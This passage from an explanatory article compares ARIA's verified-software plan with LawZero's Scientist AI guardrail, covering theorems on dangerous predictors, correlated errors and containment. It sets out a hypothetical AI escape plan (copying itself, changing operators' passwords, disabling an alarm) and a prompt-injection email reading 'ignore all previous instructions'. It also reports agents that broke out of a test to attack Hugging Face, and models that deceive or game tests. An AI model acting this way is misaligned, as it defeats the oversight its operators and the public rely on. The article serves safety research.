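log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α.

If the chance of harm in the toxin example were 1% without an answer, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.7. Log-odds put a lot of weight on changes to small risks. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% scores 0.70, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% scores 0.41, although it adds ten times as much risk. With α at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second.

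The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. That assumption is reasonable for questions about toxins, but a grid controller that receives no instructions during a storm may cause a blackout. The authors accept that a system taking actions needs a cautious default, but leave the design of that default to later work.

### The main theorem

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so it might stop at a dangerous predictor on the way. The main theorem limits the probability of this. It uses five terms:

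- H is a harmful event that the designers choose, such as an AI taking control of the grid in a way that operators cannot reverse.
- A predictor is **dangerous** if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. This covers the whole period of use.
- A **loss band** is a group of predictors with nearly the same score on J.
- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks have random weights.
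- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Suppose training has a 70% chance of ending in a band where 1 in a billion random predictors is dangerous, and a 30% chance of ending in a band where 1 in a million is. Suppose also that training makes these shares at most 50 times larger. R is then 1 in a million, C is 50, and the theorem limits the risk to 1 in 20,000. The proof adds up the risk over the bands, replacing each band's share with the largest one. The theorem holds for any finite C, but the limit is useful only if C and R are small.

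LawZero acknowledges that nobody can calculate either number in practice. R is especially hard to measure in the bands that matter most. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so researchers can't estimate R by generating many random networks and counting the dangerous ones among the good predictors.

The theorem requires less than the wider safety argument. Formally, it needs only that H, the risk limit and the width of the bands are fixed, that a finite C holds for every band and every training step, and that training never reaches a group of predictors that had zero probability at the start.

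| Assumption | Purpose | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Keeps R small | Informal argument |
| Training does not strongly favour dangerous predictors within a band | Keeps C small | Informal argument from consequence invariance |
| Only the posterior gets a perfect score | Makes honesty the target | Design requirement |
| Training includes enough questions about harm | Makes errors about harm affect the score | Design requirement |
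| Nobody has arranged the prior or the records to cause harm | Keeps the target itself safe | Assumed |
| The guardrail would keep the total risk within the limit if the predictor matched the posterior exactly | Keeps small permitted risks from adding up | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
| The scaffold follows explicit, audited criteria | Keeps hidden goals out of the surrounding code | Design requirement |

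The assumption about the guardrail is easy to violate. With α at 0.5, the scaffold would release an answer that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. If the effects of ten such answers multiply, the odds become about 58 times as high, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 170.

A simpler result in an appendix does not need C or R. With unlimited training, the system becomes as safe as the exact posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This still requires an adequate guardrail and a predictor that converges for the questions people actually ask. The supporting argument for accuracy assumes that the records are correctly contextualised and eventually reveal all they can about the world, that at least one of the causal models considered is correct, and that causal laws stay the same in future. It also assumes that facts usually explain the records better than other people's statements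 do, and that factual statements keep their intended meaning in new subjects.

Both results measure danger by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes. If the records contain no sign that heat weakens line A, a predictor that overlooks the effect does not count as dangerous, even if its forecasts lead an operator to black out a city. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, AI agents that developers build on top of a predictor, and mistakes that are not part of a coordinated pattern.

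### Why serious harm would take many false answers

The argument that R is small covers only harms that require many errors, or a few very large ones. It excludes, for example, a single bad forecast that trips a power line. Suppose an AI controller tries to escape its operators' control and needs ten steps to do so, including copying its software to another server, changing the operators' passwords and disabling an alarm. The guardrail stops the plan if it recognises the danger of any one step.

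Suppose that within one loss band, 1 in 100 predictors wrongly approves any given step. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that approve all ten steps is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. In a similar example in the paper, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users. Harming each user takes 100 wrongly approved replies, so a predictor would have to make 10,000 errors, and the share that would make them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The authors call the calculation illustrative and say their theorem does not assume independence.

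If the errors are correlated, the result is very different. In each row of this table, every step still has a 1% error rate.

| How the errors are related | Share of predictors that approve all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 predictors has a flaw that makes it approve each step 90% of the time | About 1 in 2,900 |
| A predictor that approves one step approves them all | 1 in 100 |

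A network's errors are likely to be correlated because a single set of weights produces all its answers. A predictor that underestimates what a controller could do with a stolen password may misjudge several steps for the same reason. A hidden goal, the authors' main concern, would make the errors even more correlated. The calculation that assumes independent errors therefore leaves out the most worrying case, and the authors have to show that such shared flaws are rare.

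Training penalises each false answer and does not reward false answers for fitting together. But the penalty may be small, since ten false answers among billions of possible questions would hardly change a predictor's score. The authors therefore compare predictors within a loss band instead of relying on the score to identify the dangerous ones.

A second theorem, in another appendix, examines one band in more detail. It limits the share of dangerous predictors after training to

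exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here N is the number of patterns of error that could cause the harm. K₀ measures how strongly the random starting weights favour dangerous predictors, and K measures how well the training signals happen to single them out. The number d, which is enormous, counts the independent ways predictors in the band can differ. Ψ measures how quickly coordinated harmful errors become rare as d grows.

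With invented values of 20 for K, 5 for K₀, a million patterns and 100 for dΨ, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. If dΨ is 30 instead, the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no limit. LawZero warns that dΨ can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely without changing their score. A shared flaw that rarely matters in ordinary forecasts could have this effect.

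This theorem also has its own assumptions. The N patterns must cover every dangerous predictor in the band, each pattern must be as rare as dΨ implies, and the starting weights must not favour dangerous predictors by more than K₀ allows. Training must be consequence-invariant, and may favour some predictors over others only through the signals that K takes into account. The authors expect K to depend on the number of errors the harm requires rather than on d, but do not prove this.

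### Experiments

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments or trained system, so only argument supports its central claim that training will very rarely produce a dangerous predictor.

The comparisons with ordinary models that Bengio described in April were still plans. The models trained from scratch would have fewer than 10 billion weights. LawZero hopes that the existing models it retrains will score steadily better on tests of deception as training continues. The July theorems assume that training starts from random weights, so they would not cover the retrained models, which have already learned to imitate people.

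Bengio told 80,000 Hours that preliminary work had shown most open models scoring worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training on anything. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training would not show that the method had made the model less capable.

LawZero also lists a 2026 study by Damiano Fornasiere, Bengio and others, which found that ordinary language models can recognise two kinds of interference with their internal signals: dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and random noise, which developers sometimes add when a model is in use. The researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to detect that it is in training. If it could, its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The study supports LawZero's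 distrust of behavioural tests, but it does not test Scientist AI.

The July paper suggests a way to test its claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starts, group them by score, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. But if researchers found none among 1,000 predictors, they could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share is below about 0.3%, a far higher limit than the "astronomically unlikely" chance Bengio described in the interview.

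### Objections and replies

In the paper, the authors answer objections they expected, and Wiblin raised others. One objection is that imperfect training might produce a network with a goal that its training never rewarded. The authors reply that either this goal would show in the Explainer's reasons or the network would have to make coordinated errors, which their theorems cover. They concede that a network may have beliefs it cannot express in words, so the Explainer will not reveal everything. Their reply then depends on coordinated errors, including correlated ones, being rare.

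An AI agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keeping the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. But LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for agents that other companies train. If a company trained its agent with the guardrail running, the agent could learn where the gaps are, and LawZero could not control that training. The guardrail could still reject actions when its estimate was uncertain. Bengio said this measure of uncertainty needs no strict guarantee, because the mathematical protection comes from elsewhere. However, that protection applies to the predictor's own goals and does not cover another system's search for the predictor's errors.

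When a forecast could change what it predicts, the predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold released that forecast, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be correct after release. There may be more than one. For example, a blackout forecast could make people charge their batteries and overload the grid, while a forecast of no blackout could also prove correct. The scaffold can then choose the forecast that leads to less harm. People can inspect the criterion for this choice because it is in the scaffold's code.

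Sometimes no forecast would be correct once released. Suppose a forecast below 20% leads to a 40% risk because nobody saves power, and a forecast of 20% or more reduces the risk to 5%. Under the paper's proposal, the scaffold would release the forecast closest to the risk that results from releasing it, which here is 20%. The predictor's own estimate of the risk after that release would be 5%, so the public would see a number that differs from the predictor's estimate.

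The authors concede that a definition of harm able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition, H, need not be perfect, because only the guardrail and the analysis use it. Training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H, so the predictor has no incentive to look for loopholes, though an agent behind the guardrail may. Bengio added in the interview that a formula for harm is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. A predictor that is unsure what a rule means would give a less certain answer, and the guardrail would probably reject the request. This protects against ambiguity but leads to more refusals, and it does not protect against a harm that the designers did not think to include.

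LawZero claimed at the paper's release that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper argues that the same training target serves both, but each refusal makes the system less useful, and nobody can judge its abilities until LawZero has compared it with ordinary models. Wiblin doubted Bengio's prediction that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if that were so, the leading companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not understand the method because its mathematics was still unpublished. He has now published the mathematics, so this explanation will become less convincing if the companies still show no interest.

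Bengio said a guardrail would need less computing power than an ordinary model because it specialises in predicting harm, but he later agreed that using Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing power needed. The later statement fits the February plan, which requires the guardrail to match the agent's abilities. A guardrail that needs little computing power may therefore be practical only for agents weaker than the most capable ones.

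Wiblin also questioned whether the money would do more good elsewhere. He argued that if there were a 50% chance of disaster and simple fixes to existing models could reduce it to 10%, those fixes would achieve four times as much as eliminating the remaining 10%. Bengio answered that both efforts could be pursued, and that developing a safer kind of AI would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend.

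## Where the two technical plans now differ

By late 2026, ARIA wanted to get safe products from AI systems without anyone having to trust those systems, while LawZero wanted to build an AI that people could trust to judge what other systems do.

| | Safeguarded AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee says | A system meets its written specification | Training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own |
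| What it covers | One finished product, such as a program, a chip design or a controller | The predictor behind its guardrail |
| What it assumes | The world model, the specification and the proof checker are right | Dangerous predictors are rare, training does not favour them, and the records reveal the important hazards |
| Whom people have to trust | Whoever writes and reviews the specification and the checker | Whoever prepares the data, trains the predictor and sets the limits on harm |
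| How it reaches users | Open-source tools due by the end of 2027, and cybersecurity projects that ARIA funds | A guardrail for existing AI agents, then larger models that companies or governments would pay for |

In July 2026 Dalrymple, by then a technical adviser to ARIA's programme, compared unsafe AI to uranium in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In the approach he described, engineers put the AI in a container, have it produce a piece of software and a proof, and take out only the software. They do not try to prove that the AI itself is safe. LawZero also starts from the idea of confinement. Earlier researchers had asked how to confine a finished superintelligence that answers questions, but in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and his co-authors propose to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely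 to develop preferences.

### A software patch for a water utility

Suppose a water company's engineers can control its pumps and chlorine dosing from home, and a flaw in the remote-access software lets strangers do the same. The company asks an AI agent to patch the flaw. This kind of job suits ARIA's plan well. Dalrymple mentioned water systems in 2025 when he told ARIA about his idea for a verified firewall, and the new thesis lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application.

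Under ARIA's plan, the agent works in a closed container. It writes the patch and a proof that only an authenticated engineer can send commands to the pumps. A small program checks the proof before the company installs the patch. Under LawZero's plan, an ordinary agent proposes one step at a time, such as opening a file, changing a line or installing the result. The predictor estimates the chance of serious harm with and without the step, and the surrounding code blocks the step if the difference is too large.

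| What goes wrong | ARIA's verified patch | LawZero's guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The patch admits anyone who sends a secret 20-character password | Catches it | Catches it if the predictor recognises the back door in the code |
| The agent tries to send the company's passwords to an outside server | The proof misses it, so the container has to stop it | Can block the step |
| Installing the patch resets the chlorine dose to the factory setting, and no rule mentions this | Misses it | Catches it if the predictor foresees the reset |
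| An email from a supplier contains a hidden instruction to turn off an alarm | Stops it if the agent has no access to the alarm | Can block the step, even if the agent obeys the email |
| A new kind of sensor fault, absent from the model and the records, hides a dangerous dose | Misses it, unless monitoring notices odd readings | Misses it |

There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible 20-character passwords that use only letters and digits. Random testing would never find the secret one, but a proof has to cover them all. The predictor would have to find the back door by reading the code, and a capable agent could disguise it.

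LawZero's approach handles the chlorine reset case better. The specification covers who can reach the pumps, so a patch can satisfy it and still poison people. LawZero's predictor can identify the danger without a rule about resets, provided it has enough knowledge of water treatment.

The email is a harder test for the guardrail than it seems. LawZero expects such tricks to have little effect on the predictor, which would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a fact about what somebody wrote. But the agent is an ordinary model and may follow the email's instructions, in which case the guardrail has to classify turning off this particular alarm as dangerous.

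Doing nothing is a poor baseline for judging a patch, because it leaves the original flaw open. Suppose the unpatched system has a 5% chance of a serious attack this month, and a patch with a hidden fault would reduce that to 4%. LawZero's rule compares the risk with and without the patch, so it would allow the faulty patch. The new thesis also gives harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification, which would have the same weakness. An absolute rule about who may send commands would reject the patch.

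### Whether ordinary frontier models will do

ARIA's plan does not need frontier models to be trustworthy as long as somebody checks their work, so its teams can use each new model as soon as it comes out. These models can already do substantial engineering. In a test cited in the new thesis, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since used their own models to verify widely used software. LawZero has to show that its training method works before it can offer anything comparable.

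Bengio argues that the danger comes from how companies train these models. In late 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compared the models to drivers who are rewarded for arriving sooner on a highway with speed detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the cleverest may hack the detectors. Unlike these detectors, a sound proof checker cannot be fooled, but it too has limited coverage. For the water company, it checks who can reach the pumps, but not whether the agent left a rule out of the draft specification or what the agent does if it escapes from its container.

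An incident in July 2026 supports this worry. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Bengio told CBS News that he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he did before the incident. LawZero has also changed its research programme to aim for earlier results, starting with evidence that a different kind of training avoids producing systems that cheat and hide it.

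The incident shows that containment is difficult. Dalrymple called containment "the easy part" in July, although he said that the highest security level defined by RAND is still out of reach with current technology. He expects that to change within a few years. The incident does not show that agents can get a false proof past a sound checker, which even all 700 together could not do.

He also expects groups of AI systems to contain the failures of individual members. If 20 systems work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on a given day, he argues, a majority will never turn on the same day. The chance of that is below 1 in 10²⁷ a day if the failures are independent. But more than half the agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which would be practically impossible if each had decided independently. LawZero's illustration of why harmful errors are rare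 has the same weakness, since it also assumes independence. Dalrymple thinks that giving the systems different standing instructions is probably enough to keep them from failing together, and that using different models is better still. The agents in the attack all came from one company, so the attack does not show whether a mixture of models would help.

Dalrymple and Bengio both see a problem with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, but they propose different remedies. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had once shown researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." Dalrymple calls OpenAI's o3 model "a pathological liar" and blames too much reinforcement learning. He says a model that learns only to pass tests will sometimes pass them by deception, and each success makes deception more likely. Bengio concludes that developers need a different training objective.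 Dalrymple thinks they can correct the problem by also training models to show good character, and that they have a commercial reason to do so because customers will not buy a model that lies to them.

This makes it harder to assess Dalrymple's hope that AI companies will train models with ARIA's proof checker, because such training still uses rewards. A model cannot pass the checker with a false proof, but if it also writes the specifications, it could learn to prefer ones that are easy to satisfy.

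Since 2025 Dalrymple has become much more optimistic about the models. He has asked each new generation, from GPT-2 onwards, questions meant to reveal whether it was becoming wise, and he says Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 were the first that seemed to be. He also cites experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to praise Hitler. He infers that good and bad behaviour lie along a single direction inside a model, so that training in one virtue should strengthen the others. The experiments tested training towards bad behaviour. Dalrymple thinks there is recent work on training towards good behaviour, but he could not recall who wrote it, and he admits that he relies more on his impressions than on the published evidence.

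His optimism is not ARIA's official position, and Ammann's thesis leaves open whether frontier models will remain steerable. LawZero does not want a wise AI. Its predictor could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. LawZero considers this an advantage because such an AI has no reason to distort its answers.

Two experiments would do the most to settle the disagreement. LawZero could extend its planned comparison of a small Scientist AI with a matching ordinary model by giving both models tasks that reward cheating. If the ordinary model cheats more as it gets larger and the Scientist AI does not, Bengio's diagnosis will look right. ARIA could have AI systems draft specifications with deliberate gaps and count how many the human reviewers find. If they find nearly all of them, the model's character matters much less to ARIA.

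### Certifying the product or the judge

A finished program is well suited to certification because it stays the same until somebody changes it, and a regulator or customer can recheck its proof without trusting the company that made it. Under the new thesis, organisations should be able to pass proofs to one another in this way, along with evidence that each proof is about the system actually in use. The approach has a precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

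Dalrymple describes verification as a way of narrowing what a system can do. His example is an automated factory that provably makes only protective masks. The proof rules out other products, such as drones, so nobody has to understand everything the robots might do.

A confined superintelligence might still hide something in a design that meets its specification. Dalrymple would therefore give it only problems with exactly one right answer. The specification would include perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, and the AI would have to prove that its answer was the only one to satisfy them. For the water company's patch, the first tiebreaker might be the fewest instructions, followed by the shortest running time, and then the alphabetical order of the names in the code. The AI could give the answer or refuse, but it could not choose a patch with a concealed weakness from among the valid ones. Dalrymple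 estimates that such tasks produce 5–12% of GDP.

LawZero's argument for certifying the judge starts from the fact that much of what an agent does, such as replying to a customer or deciding which alarm to look at first, has no formal specification. In April, Bengio dismissed the idea of a formula for harm. He was criticising the dominant approach in "safe-by-design" AI, though he did not name ARIA. He told 80,000 Hours that this approach aims for a 100% guarantee, while he promises only a vanishingly small probability of disaster.

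Bengio's description fits the strictest versions of the approach better than ARIA's current plan. ARIA's specifications can allow a small probability of harm, and its first projects concern software rules, which people can write down exactly. The water company doesn't have to define harm to specify who may send a command. But Bengio's objection applies in full once ARIA's teams start deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable.

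Bengio distinguishes two kinds of monitor that companies use today. A small network takes little compute, but a more capable agent can find its blind spots. A full language model may be capable enough, but it might be dishonest. He wants a judge that is both capable and honest. ARIA's proof checker avoids both problems because checking a proof takes no intelligence, so a cleverer agent gains no advantage over it. But the checker can judge only what somebody has written down.

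The plans also handle knowledge of the physical world differently. For example, if a pump in a city's water network stops suddenly, a pressure wave travels through the pipes and can burst them. Known equations describe the wave, but solving them for the whole city takes a lot of computation. Dalrymple would let a neural network propose a solution, then have a checker put it back into the equations and measure the error. Engineers would still need a mathematical argument to turn that error into a bound on the pressure. LawZero's predictor would estimate the chance of a burst directly. That is quicker and needs no equations, but nobody could check the estimate in the same way.

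Dalrymple says his world model has to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%". Critics often mistake it for a simulator, he says, but it does not have to predict the weather in 15 years' time. He expects such a model to be feasible because good scientific theories tend to be simple, even when the machines people build with them are not. LawZero relies on the same preference for simple explanations when its predictor weighs one theory against another. Unlike LawZero, Dalrymple wants people to audit the theories, and he thinks a model of everything science knows about the Earth would occupy thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

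A fair comparison would give both systems the same few hundred patches with known faults. Some faults would break a written rule, and others would cause harm that no rule mentions. The proof checker should catch every fault of the first kind and none of the second. It is unclear how many of each kind the predictor would catch, or how many good patches it would block. If the predictor found nearly all the back doors that experts could devise, ARIA's extra work would be worth much less. If it missed many of them, a guardrail alone would not be safe enough for a water company.

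### Stronger defences or a different kind of AI

Dalrymple's original plan needed the world to agree on a safe way of using AI, which he no longer thinks is politically feasible. He told The Cognitive Revolution that rogue AI is now unavoidable. He cites a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. If China's leaders believe the project may succeed, he argues, they have little reason to accept a slowdown. The companies and governments in the race may also prefer racing to everyone slowing down.

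Stronger defences do not depend on an agreement. A verified gateway protects the water company from a foreign government, a criminal with a stolen model, or an AI that has escaped from its developer. LawZero's guardrail can restrain only the agents that somebody connects to it. Dalrymple also thinks this strategy suits computer networks unusually well, because defenders can win outright. He considers biological attacks harder to stop, though masks and buildings that keep out contaminated air would help.

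Ammann sees her work in similar terms. In her profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she describes her field as AI assurance and "civilisational resilience". She wants to enable "independently verifiable claims" about AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, from computer chips to coordination between organisations. In January 2026, she discussed secure code and formal guarantees on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, which took a slow AI takeoff, meaning a gradual rise in AI's abilities, as its starting point.

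The case for changing AI itself is that society cannot verify everything a superintelligence might attack. An AI that cannot get through the water company's gateway might persuade an engineer to change the chlorine dose. Because the engineer is authenticated, the proof about the gateway would still hold, but it would not prevent the change. If the most capable systems had no goals that would lead them to attempt such attacks, defenders would have fewer to anticipate.

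Bengio also wants AI development to slow down. He told CBS News that the urgent task is to "stop this crazy advance" towards systems that people may be unable to control. He is particularly concerned about the computing power that companies use to train the next generation of models, which he says exceeds what they use to run the current ones. He also thinks a safe method would make regulation easier, because governments would not have to choose between safety and economic growth. Under the treaty he proposes, countries would agree to build advanced AI only with Scientist AI or another method that offers strong assurances, not to use that AI to dominate others, and to share its benefits. Verified products from ARIA's toolkit might meet that standard for narrow uses.

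Bengio and Dalrymple differ on slowing down partly because they judge the politics differently. Dalrymple says that if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more, it would be easy to agree not to build dangerous AI. He also thinks the United States and China could agree to keep their most capable models from the public and offer them only to vetted organisations, because both could still compete. Bengio wants more research into how countries that distrust each other could verify a treaty. Dalrymple designed ARIA's open proof checker partly for such verification.

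Dalrymple and Bengio also differ in how much risk they will accept. Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 5%, according to the title of his podcast episode. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance was unacceptable to him. He could therefore accept Dalrymple's more hopeful estimate and still want to change how companies build AI.

Each strategy faces a practical test by the end of 2027. ARIA's test is whether companies that run critical systems install the verified software, and whether it then stops attacks that would have succeeded before. The new thesis leaves open whether ARIA will fund another round of applications in 2027, which would show whether the tools are ready for more than software. LawZero's test is whether it can use its small models to persuade a leading company or a group of governments to train a large one from scratch. However good Bengio's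 mathematics is, defences will be the only protection left if no developer adopts the method.

### How the plans could work together

LawZero's July paper lists ARIA as a funder, and Ammann's thesis cites the 2024 joint paper. Neither the thesis nor LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a joint project. But parts of the two plans fit together, and one connection would not need an agreement.

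LawZero plans to include computer-checked proofs in its predictor's training data, and ARIA's toolkit should produce many such proofs. ARIA's planned proof database, Kolm, will exchange results with the proof language Lean, and ARIA makes its tools open by default. LawZero could use any proofs that ARIA's teams publish.

A predictor could also help to write formal models. Suppose the water company's engineers ask the predictor what could still go wrong with a patch that meets every rule. It might estimate an 8% chance of harm and give the reset of the chlorine dose as the main reason. The engineers would add a rule about resets, and the agent would have to produce a new proof. If the warning was mistaken, the company would have wasted some time, but the proof would be no less sound. The predictor might still miss a gap, but it would have no goal that hiding one would serve. That would answer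 part of Ammann's concern about relying on AI to explain specifications to people.

In LawZero's July paper, the predictor can similarly use a sketch of a proof to estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true. ARIA's agents could work on the most promising sketches first. This would follow the division of labour that Dalrymple described in July, in which neural networks may do much of the reasoning as long as the proof rests on assumptions that people can read.

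ARIA's cybersecurity teams could in turn help LawZero by verifying the code around its predictor, so that no action bypasses the guardrail.

For now, such a combination would have to use an ordinary frontier model in place of the predictor. The new thesis already includes AI systems that suggest models and point out hidden assumptions, and one of its aims is to keep control of scientific work away from "unexplainable 'black boxes'". LawZero's predictor would be a neural network too, so ARIA's engineers would still have to translate its suggestions into formal rules and review each one.
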